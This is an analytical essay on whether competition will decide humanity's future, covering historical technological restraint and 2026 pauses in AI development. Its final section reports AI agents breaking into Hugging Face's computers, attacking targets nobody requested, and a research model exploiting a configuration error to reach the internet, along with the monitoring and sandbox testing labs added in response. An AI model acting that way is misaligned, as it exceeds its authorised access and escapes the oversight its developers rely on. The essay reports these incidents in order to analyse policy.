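If a group can defend itself easily enough, it doesn't need to agree on anything with its rivals. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islanders, hunter-gatherers on islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced foragers from most of the good land on the continents, but for a long time they couldn't reach the most remote islands. The sea protected the islanders, so they didn't need to be richer or better armed than farmers.

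This protection lasted only until other people built better ships. Japan lost a similar advantage when American steamships arrived in 1853. Some Andamanese still live as foragers, but they now depend partly on the Indian government, which keeps outsiders away from the most isolated group. Relying on a far stronger power's decision to leave them alone is much less secure than being out of reach.

Future technology might make defence easier again. So might the expansion of the universe, which within tens of billions of years will put groups of galaxies out of one another's reach. Shulman's patient colonists are waiting for that time, when anyone who still held territory could use it as they wished. Assadi isn't sure people would be willing to give up so much now for benefits so far in the future.

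Defence also protects only what a group already has. The Andamanese kept their islands but had no influence over what happened on the continents. If most people wanted the universe to be full of happy lives, a few safe refuges would be a poor substitute.

### How likely is an evolutionary future?

Assadi uses his three conditions to set a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. If competition is certain to decide the outcome whenever all three are missing, then the probability must be at least as high as the chance that they are all missing:

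P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

This is a lower bound because a world government or treaty could exist and still fail to control competition. Assadi gives no numbers, but it is easy to see what different numbers would imply.

| Chance that each condition is missing | Lower bound |
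|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.37 | 0.05 |

If the three factors are equal, each must be below about 0.37 to bring the bound under 5 per cent. Someone who accepted those numbers would think a world government fairly likely, strong coordination fairly likely without one, and defensive advantage fairly likely if both of those fail. Great confidence in a single condition would also be enough, so someone who was 96 per cent sure of a lasting world government could ignore the other two.

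The factors affect one another, so estimating each one separately would be a mistake. If countries are too suspicious to form a world government, they will probably also find it hard to keep treaties, which raises the second factor. But a world government might instead never form because conquest is too difficult, in which case defence is probably strong, which lowers the third. Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not. If we count every singleton as either a world government or a case of strong coordination, his view puts the first two factors together below a half.

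To steer the process, a world government would also have to form before competition changed what people wanted, and last for more than a few centuries. Someone who thinks a world government will probably exist at some point may therefore still give the first factor a high value.

The bound also assumes that humanity doesn't go extinct or lose power to uncontrolled AI first. Assadi therefore multiplies it by the chance that neither happens. If the chance of one or the other is 20 per cent, a bound of 0.34 falls to about 0.27. This drop is hardly reassuring, because it comes entirely from the chance of catastrophe.

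### Does competition always win if nothing stops it?

The calculation depends on the premise that competition must prevail when all three conditions are missing. Assadi supports this mainly by saying that it is hard to see what else could prevent an evolutionary future. He could be wrong in at least three ways.

Competition might be too weak or too slow. Customs and religions that seem to bring no advantage have lasted for many centuries without a global government. In the growth example, a restrained group that falls behind by one percentage point a year still has half the world's resources after 225 years. Assadi can reply that selection has had little time to work while technology has been changing so quickly, and that it will have much longer in future. This reply makes his premise more convincing over millions of years than over the next two or three centuries.

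Competition might also leave people's values unchanged. If a restrained group can copy whatever works for its rivals and still keep its own goals, its share needn't shrink. Writers on AI call this "strategy-stealing", and Carlsmith discusses several ways it could fail in his talk *Can goodness compete?*. The growth example suggests one of them. A group whose goal is to enjoy its wealth now can't copy a rival that invests everything without giving up that goal. Patient groups could copy the rival, but if they never reached a point where it was safe to stop, they would have to live like their competitors forever, and the world would look much the same as if their values had disappeared.

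Finally, competition might produce something that people would have chosen anyway. That wouldn't count as an evolutionary future, which has to go in a direction that almost no one would have picked. Carlsmith allows that intelligence, consciousness and cooperation might be useful enough to survive even in a "locust world", where agents care only about expanding. He still finds it plausible that competition would remove much of what people care about most.

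Someone who takes these doubts seriously can multiply by a fourth factor, the probability that competition leads somewhere almost nobody wanted if none of the three conditions holds. In Assadi's version, this factor is 1. If it were 0.5, someone who put each of the other three factors at 0.7 would get a lower bound of 0.17 instead of 0.34, before allowing for extinction or an AI takeover.

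## Has deliberate restraint slowed technologies before?

Assadi's premise that competition prevails unless something stops it would be easier to doubt if people had often turned down technologies they stood to gain from. Restraint here means deliberately not developing or using a technology, or doing so more slowly, despite an incentive to go ahead.

In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy (2000), then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, proposed giving up whole lines of research. He worried that the products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves, so that one accident or one malicious person could do enormous harm. He rejected defensive shields, such as the artificial immune system for the biosphere that Drexler had suggested, because such a system might attack the biosphere itself. The remaining option was what he called relinquishment, limiting the pursuit of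 certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy knew relinquishment would be harder than nuclear arms control. Governments developed the worst weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, whereas the new technologies were coming from companies trying to make money. Instruments can detect a nuclear test, but a laboratory that breeds a dangerous germ may look much like one that makes vaccines. Joy thought relinquishment would need inspections on an unprecedented scale, along with scientists who would take an ethical oath and report colleagues who broke it. He was also struck by how projects gain momentum. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, yet the physicists carried on after Germany surrendered.

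*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply posted on Extropy.org a few weeks after Bill Joy's essay, called his thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic. Kurzweil argued in *The Singularity Is Near* that giving up whole fields would take a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He accepted narrower limits, such as a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the wild. Both replies rest on the determinist view that competition gets anything useful built sooner or later.

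History can show whether people ever hold back from a particular technology that would benefit them, and what happens when they do, but not whether relinquishment on Joy's scale would work, because nobody has tried it.

### Three temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, began collecting examples of deliberate restraint in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case qualifies if someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them, so a company that drops a drug for fear of lawsuits doesn't count. The researchers looked for candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then studied the promising ones in detail. These cases can show that restraint happens, but not how often, because the project didn't count the cases where people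 went ahead.

The researcher Jeffrey Heninger has completed three studies. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists cases that looked plausible but the group hadn't investigated, including airships and human genetic engineering.

The largest temptation by estimated value is geoengineering, in this case spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and could save the world $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Until 2006, even publishing on the subject was taboo, and only one or two papers came out each year. Then Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published one, and by 2009 there were more than fifty a year.

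Outdoor geoengineering experiments have met more resistance. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, funding bodies tend to follow their advice, and small environmental groups have campaigned against individual experiments. AEI's *The promise of geoengineering*, which favours the technology, mentions projects in Sweden and California that ended after a backlash. Opponents stopping experiments is part of the reason nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, and governments then cite that lack of evidence as the reason they can't use it.

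The temptation is smaller than the trillions suggest, though, because the gains would be spread across the whole world. AI Impacts puts the net gain to a large country at around $10 billion a year, and thinks an oil company would barely come out ahead after paying for the spraying and facing public anger. A business that sold the service to governments might have a stronger incentive. Stardust, a start-up that wants to do this, announced in October 2025 that it had raised $60 million.

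The second study is about nuclear power, where countries have made different choices. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from it. Italy voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed all its plants by 1990. Germany decided to phase it out after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut its last reactors in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's plants added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated gain from avoiding accidents and waste was about $0.2 billion.

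The United States never banned nuclear power, but it added many safety rules. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Construction then almost stopped. Heninger calculates that under different rules, replacing coal with nuclear for a fifth of American electricity could have saved $16 billion a year and up to 20,000 lives. Replacing natural gas would have saved far fewer lives and hardly any money. He admits that the costs of nuclear power are highly disputed, so some of the apparent restraint may have been reluctance to buy something expensive.

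These decisions have also proved easier to reverse than they seemed. The restraint had lasted through decades of plentiful electricity. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) describes American policies that would reduce oversight of new reactors so that companies can build them faster, and says AI companies' urgent demand for electricity has put unprecedented pressure on regulators.

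The third case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them, showing in about two months whether the vaccine works. The organisation 1DaySooner found 38,000 people willing to take part in such trials for Covid-19, but the first one began only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials. AI Impacts (2023) estimates that challenge trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months and prevented roughly 20,000 to 110,000 deaths in the United States, depending on the method of calculation. These figures are rough, and Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports another estimate of the time saved, one to eight months.

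The main obstacle was the ethics boards that review medical research. A board that approves a trial in which someone dies can expect a scandal, but it gets little credit for a trial that saves thousands. Pfizer or Moderna might have earned billions more by finishing early, but neither could overrule the boards.

Rick Korzekwa, summing up the studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, concludes that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. He adds that stopping people from using a technology also slows its improvement. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until construction slowed and builders had fewer chances to learn. But he thinks the best reason to doubt the collection is that it's unclear who could have captured the technologies' value. This weakness is serious because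 a country would keep most of the benefit of giving its engineers brain implants but would share the benefit of cooling the planet with everyone.

### The technologies nobody remembers

Matthijs Maas, who works on law and AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that restraint is more common than people think. He counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, and says that states abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. Edward Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

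Maas thinks historians undercount cases of restraint. People remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, while a weapon that nobody built gets a brief mention or leaves no record at all. When people do hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if it could have.

That is a fair warning, but the missing records could also mislead in the other direction, because many forgotten projects must have been bad ideas. Maas includes electric cars, which competed well with petrol cars in the United States around 1900 and then lost, he says, because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Electric cars also had heavy batteries that soon ran down, which would have been enough to explain the loss. He grants that the motives are often hard to establish, that some projects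 ended because of cost or bureaucratic infighting, and that restraint seems to have come from real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only a few cases.

His list also mixes different kinds of decision. In a comment on LessWrong, Maas distinguishes restraint that one party chooses alone, restraint that several agree on, and restraint that outsiders impose. If Britain alone gave up a weapon, other countries could still have it. Whether restraint eases competitive pressure depends mostly on whether everyone who could gain by going ahead holds back for long enough.

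### Did Japan give up the gun?

Dafoe's main example was Tokugawa Japan, which supposedly forgot how to make firearms until American warships arrived in 1853. The story comes largely from *Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College. Perrin claimed that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than two centuries after 1637 and came to have almost none.

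Japanese historians have rejected this since the 1980s. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, explains that the "sword hunt" of 1588 ordered villagers to hand over all kinds of weapons, including firearms, but officials were mainly interested in swords, which marked a man as a warrior. Villagers kept their guns to hunt and to kill animals that ate their crops. In some major parts of the Kumamoto domain, they had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number had risen to 586 by 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than a thousand guns, while the domain's warriors had 200.

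The shogunate controlled the main gunsmithing centres, however, and output at Sakai, one of the largest, fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to 500 a year or fewer by about 1700. Japan had no major wars after 1638, so its armies had little reason to order guns or improve them, and by 1853 its weapons were far behind Europe's and America's.

This makes Japan a weaker example of restraint than Dafoe suggests. The shoguns kept guns from their rivals and let military technology stagnate, but they never persuaded the country to renounce guns. His point about competition still holds, and may even be stronger, since the stagnation lasted only while Japan had no one to fight.

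### Replacing CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, non-flammable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring.

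Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon went further. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010. Every member state of the United Nations has joined the protocol. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 condition in the 2060s.

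CFCs were easier to restrict than most technologies for several reasons. A few large companies produced most of the world's supply, and the biggest, DuPont, could also make the replacements. People could keep using refrigerators, because only one of the chemicals inside them had to change. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join brought little advantage, and a fund paid poorer countries to convert their factories.

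Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and the following year they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. Many of the chemicals that replaced the banned ones are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce those as well.

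### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment was the American decision to stop developing biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in November 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. According to Joy, the reasoning was that these weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so the United States would be making weapons for its future enemies. A treaty banning biological weapons opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975.

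The Soviet Union signed the treaty and at about the same time began expanding its biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

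The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and negotiations to add verification collapsed in 2001. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed the Americans were cheating too, which nobody could disprove. The Soviet programme was large and stayed mostly hidden for more than fifteen years, so a much smaller one could probably stay hidden for longer. The US State Department has said in recent years that it believes Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes.

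American restraint seems to have held for more than half a century, even after the Soviet violation came to light, partly because the United States gave up less than it appeared to. Biological weapons are slow and unpredictable and can infect the side that uses them, and a country with thousands of nuclear warheads didn't need them to deter an attack. The Soviet Union also had the warheads and still pursued biological weapons, so having a substitute doesn't guarantee restraint.

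### Cloned and edited children

Of these cases, reproductive technology comes closest to human development, since it could change what people are. When scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many people expected a cloned child within a few years. Dozens of countries banned the practice, and the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. A few groups have claimed to have cloned a baby, but none has offered proof.

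Safety is much of the reason that humans have not been cloned. Most cloned animal embryos die, and some of the animals that survive birth are unhealthy. Demand is also small, because infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm, and few people want a child who is a genetic copy of someone. Cloning gives parents no obvious advantage over other parents, and most people find it repellent, so the ban has had little demand to hold back.

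Editing an embryo's genes could be much more tempting, because it might make a child healthier or more able, and she could pass the change on to her own children. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV, and a third edited child was born in 2019. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none explicitly allowed it in general.

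The authorities didn't learn that He Jiankui had edited the twins' genes until after they were born. His punishment may have discouraged others, but it couldn't undo the edits. For most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease, doctors can screen embryos and choose a healthy one, which removes the best medical argument for editing. But screening can't add a trait that neither parent has, and parents might start to compete by using editing to add such traits. Investors have started to take an interest. In 2025 a San Francisco company called Preventive announced $30 million in funding for research into whether editing embryos can be made safe, and said it wouldn't go ahead unless the research showed that it can.

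### A warning about mirror life

The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. The proteins in every known organism consist of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A whole mirror bacterium would be far harder to make.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, one made of mirror images of the molecules in natural life, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against it. Viruses and other natural predators might also be unable to attack it. The scientists thought it would take at least ten years to build. Several of them stopped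 their own work towards making one or its components.

Hundreds of people have since discussed the danger at conferences, beginning with one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. They broadly agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria, but disagree about how far research towards them should go. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, would help chemists make drugs, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in its annual statement on the Doomsday Clock, complained that the international community still had no plan to deal with the risk.

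This is closer to what Joy wanted than any other case on record, since scientists gave up a line of research before anyone could complete it. This is also the easiest time to give it up, because no company depends on mirror bacteria for its profits, no army has them, and chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them. Scientists have not yet had a strong incentive to break the agreement, such as a way to make a fortune from mirror cells.

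### What the lasting cases have in common

| Case | Who held back from what | How long | Was there a substitute? | Could others see a violation? | Was it unprofitable anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Governments, from outdoor tests and use | Since the 1970s | Cutting emissions, at greater cost | Yes, if done on a large scale | Not for the world, but the gain to any one country is modest |
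| Nuclear power | Some countries, from building or running plants | Since 1987 in Italy; weakening elsewhere | Coal, gas, wind and solar | Yes | Partly, and regulation made it more so |
| Covid-19 challenge trials | Ethics boards and companies, from early trials | About a year | Ordinary trials, which were slower | Yes, for any trial used to win approval | No |
| Firearms in Japan | The shogunate, from large-scale production and improvement | About 200 years | Swords were enough for keeping order | Mostly, within Japan | Largely, because there were no wars |
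| CFCs | Nearly every country, from production | Since 1987 | Yes, other chemicals | Yes, from measurements of the air | No, until substitutes became available |
| Biological weapons | The United States, then the treaty's members | Since 1969; the Soviet Union cheated | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Rarely | Their military value was doubtful |
| Human cloning | Scientists and most governments | Since 1997 | IVF and donors | Not reliably | Mostly, because few people want it |
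| Heritable gene editing | Most governments and scientists | One known breach, in 2018 | Embryo screening, for most diseases | Often only after a birth | Not if it became safe |
| Mirror life | Scientists working towards it | Since 2024 | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Not reliably, though few laboratories could do it | Nobody knows yet |

Almost every row of the table includes a substitute, but some substitutes are much better than others. A new refrigerant does the same job as the old one, which removes most of the pressure to cheat. An ordinary vaccine trial leaves that pressure in place because it takes longer while people are dying. Restraint is also easier to maintain when cheating is visible, though the case of cloning shows that it can last without that visibility if few people want to cheat.

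The most important feature these cases share is probably that those who held back didn't lose much to those who went ahead. Parents who refused to clone themselves, for example, didn't put their children at a disadvantage in the job market. Maas identifies other features that helped countries hold back on their own, including a long development period without profitable products, control by a single institution, and public dislike of the technology.

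The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are the best evidence against this explanation, because nuclear weapons do bring power. Many of the states that gave up their programmes had a nuclear-armed ally, which gave them a kind of substitute, and others faced strong pressure from the United States or the Soviet Union. Even so, nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the rest can tolerate this because those nine haven't used them to absorb everyone else. They would find it harder to tolerate nine countries whose uploads doubled in number every week.

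None of these cases therefore shows whether restraint would hold against the kind of advantage that drives Bostrom's and Assadi's scenarios, one that continues to grow and that its owner can keep. Restraint on geoengineering and cloning refutes the claim that people build everything they can, but not Dafoe's weaker claim that people will adopt a technology if refusing it means losing to those who accept it.

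### Decades of evidence about centuries

Most of these restraints began within living memory, so their record provides very little evidence about which could last for centuries. Suppose five had each lasted fifty years without failing, a better record than the real one, for a total of 250 years of experience. If each restraint had the same chance of failing in any year, an annual risk as high as 1.2 per cent would still produce such a record about one time in twenty. At that risk, a restraint would have less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting 300 years. The same record would also be consistent with a risk close to zero.

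The real cases are a worse guide than this, since researchers chose many of them because they lasted. The risk also won't stay constant. Editing genes and building organisms from parts have become much cheaper, and a technology that only a few laboratories can use today may be usable by thousands in fifty years. Japan's two centuries of restraint are the longest in the table, and they depended on foreign rivals staying away.

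Restraint can be useful without lasting for centuries. If people expect better institutions, or better ways of checking that others comply, a delay of thirty years might be long enough to get them. Each generation could also renew a ban for its own reasons, as Italians did in 2011, when 94 per cent of voters rejected a plan to bring back nuclear power.

How much a single violation of a ban matters depends on the technology. When factories released CFC-11 illegally, the authorities could stop them, and the ozone layer went on recovering. If a mirror bacterium escaped, or an upload wanted to copy itself without limit, one violation could be enough to defeat the ban, because the copies could keep multiplying.

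## Is restraint slowing AI now?

Restraint is harder with AI than with cloning or mirror life, because a company or country that gets ahead could gain an advantage that keeps growing. AI is also relevant to all three ways people might lose control of their development. Companies can already copy and edit AI systems, and these systems could speed up research on brain implants and uploading, or replace the human work that gives people influence.

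In 2026 the leading AI companies stopped parts of their work several times, and some of their chief executives asked the whole industry to slow down. The stoppages were short, and the technology seems to have improved faster than in 2025.

### What the companies stopped

In February Anthropic moved away from restraint by dropping a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. This is the kind of change one would expect from competitive pressure.

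In July a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists other break-ins by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta during security tests. Anthropic found its own cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

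OpenAI stopped more work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August because it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The new safeguards included monitoring, which added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of whatever OpenAI monitored. If staff couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm was false, they were supposed to stop the work.

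A few weeks later, another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports. During the pause, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about the model's unauthorised behaviour.

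| Company | What it held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in August | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic | Some higher-risk training | Several weeks in the summer | Break-ins by its own models |
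| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, ending 1 October | A research model reached the internet |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | Unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No single incident |

### Repairs and restraint

Most of these stoppages were for repairs. An airline that grounds its planes after a crash wants to fly them again as soon as it has fixed the fault, and OpenAI restarted once it had patched the flaws its agents found. Such repairs may prevent a disaster, but they don't involve deciding how capable AI should become or how much of people's work it should take over. They are therefore weak evidence that humanity can choose its direction.

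Anthropic's delay in November comes closer to restraint for the sake of the long run. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

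Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, points out that no outsider saw the original November date and that Anthropic decides when the safety work is good enough. In October, the company had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the documents for its stock market listing. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic postponed something. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

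Anthropic may have made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. But the model already existed, so Anthropic lost some of its commercial advantage without necessarily slowing its research.

### The request for an extra year or two

An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed that the industry improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in the Hugging Face break-in a large group of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

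Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for one. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act independently, so researchers would have had little to study. He now thinks researchers could learn a lot from current models, and that if a slowdown gave them "an extra year or two" before AI became critically dangerous, they could greatly reduce the risk.

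His plan had three steps:

1. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

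Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. None of the three offered to stop, and Amodei wrote that pacing would give companies time to make their models safe without halting training or technical progress.

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and safety measures that keep up with capability. Under this law, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. If such models arrived every six months, each would be unavailable for that work for a third to a half of the time until the next one arrived. Anthropic's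 own voluntary wait is 14 days, or about 8 per cent of the time, and exempts safety research.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied within hours with their own proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says people must preserve "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future". It calls for limits on how far AI's intelligence can exceed people's, because even a system that did exactly what it was told might become too complicated for anyone to control. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control.

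OpenAI suggests measuring intelligence partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that consistently gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, which falls to 5 if the probability rises to one in five. Regulators could in principle require new safeguards each time perplexity fell below a threshold. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI also hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

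This is still the closest any leading developer has come to treating the direction of human development as something people should decide. But a cap on superintelligence would leave much of the problem unsolved, because gradual disempowerment requires only AI that is about as good as people and cheaper.

### What governments did

President Trump refused to slow AI down. He wrote that fears about AI escaping human control were overblown and that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it doesn't require anyone to build AI more slowly. Amodei welcomed it because it recommended steps similar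 to his embedded evaluators.

Chinese officials and newspapers didn't think the proposed slowdown would help China. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Trump and the newspaper were objecting to different things. If American companies slowed down alone, China could catch up. But Amodei also wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and measures to stop Chinese companies from copying American models, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. To Beijing, a slowdown combined with those controls could look like a way for the United States to slow down and still keep its lead.

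After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about superintelligence. The channel could help during an emergency, when each side needs to know whether the other has attacked it or merely lost control of a system, but it doesn't limit what either country can build. Susan Rice, a national security adviser under President Obama, has proposed going much further, with a negotiated freeze on training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that people stay in control.

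### A prediction from December 2025

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 30 December 2025) predicted that voluntary pauses in AI development "will fail to materialize or will collapse quickly". Dasdan's reason is competitive pressure. AI has many independent developers, each of which does better by going ahead at the others' expense, and nobody can easily enforce an agreement to hold back. He adds that every feature that helped countries control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is weaker or absent in AI. For example, AI has both economic and military value, and software is easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant.

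The first half of the prediction was wrong, since companies voluntarily paused several times within a year. Whether any of those pauses collapsed is harder to judge. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, but the company seems to have ended them because it had finished its repairs. If a company says it will stop until it has fixed a fault, and restarts once it has done so, the pause has not collapsed. Dasdan's wording would let a defender count every short pause as support for the theory, so the reason a pause ended is more informative than its length.

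Under Dasdan's stricter test, his theory would be false if major developers took part in a voluntary pause of at least 12 months that others could verify. Nothing in 2026 came near this. Anthropic's six-week delay involves one company and one stage of training, and outsiders can't fully check it. But a pause would have had to begin almost as soon as Dasdan published to reach 12 months by the end of 2026, so the lack of one isn't yet strong support for his theory.

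Two of his other predictions did better. He expected safety commitments to erode as AI became more capable, and Anthropic dropped its pause pledge two months later. He also expected the race to intensify. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company that stopped for six weeks would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in 92 weeks before. However, METR attributes much of the acceleration to help from AI itself, which could have sped up progress without fiercer competition.

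Some of Dasdan's claims about AI look doubtful after 2026. He thinks restraint looks like weakness in this industry because leading brings prestige. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both advertised their restraint, and Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its delay. The delay may have had little to do with the rise, because an index was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it. Dasdan also calls the barriers to entry low, at hundreds of millions of dollars, but Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that training the newest models costs billions. If only a few companies can afford that, an agreement between them is easier to imagine than one between hundreds.

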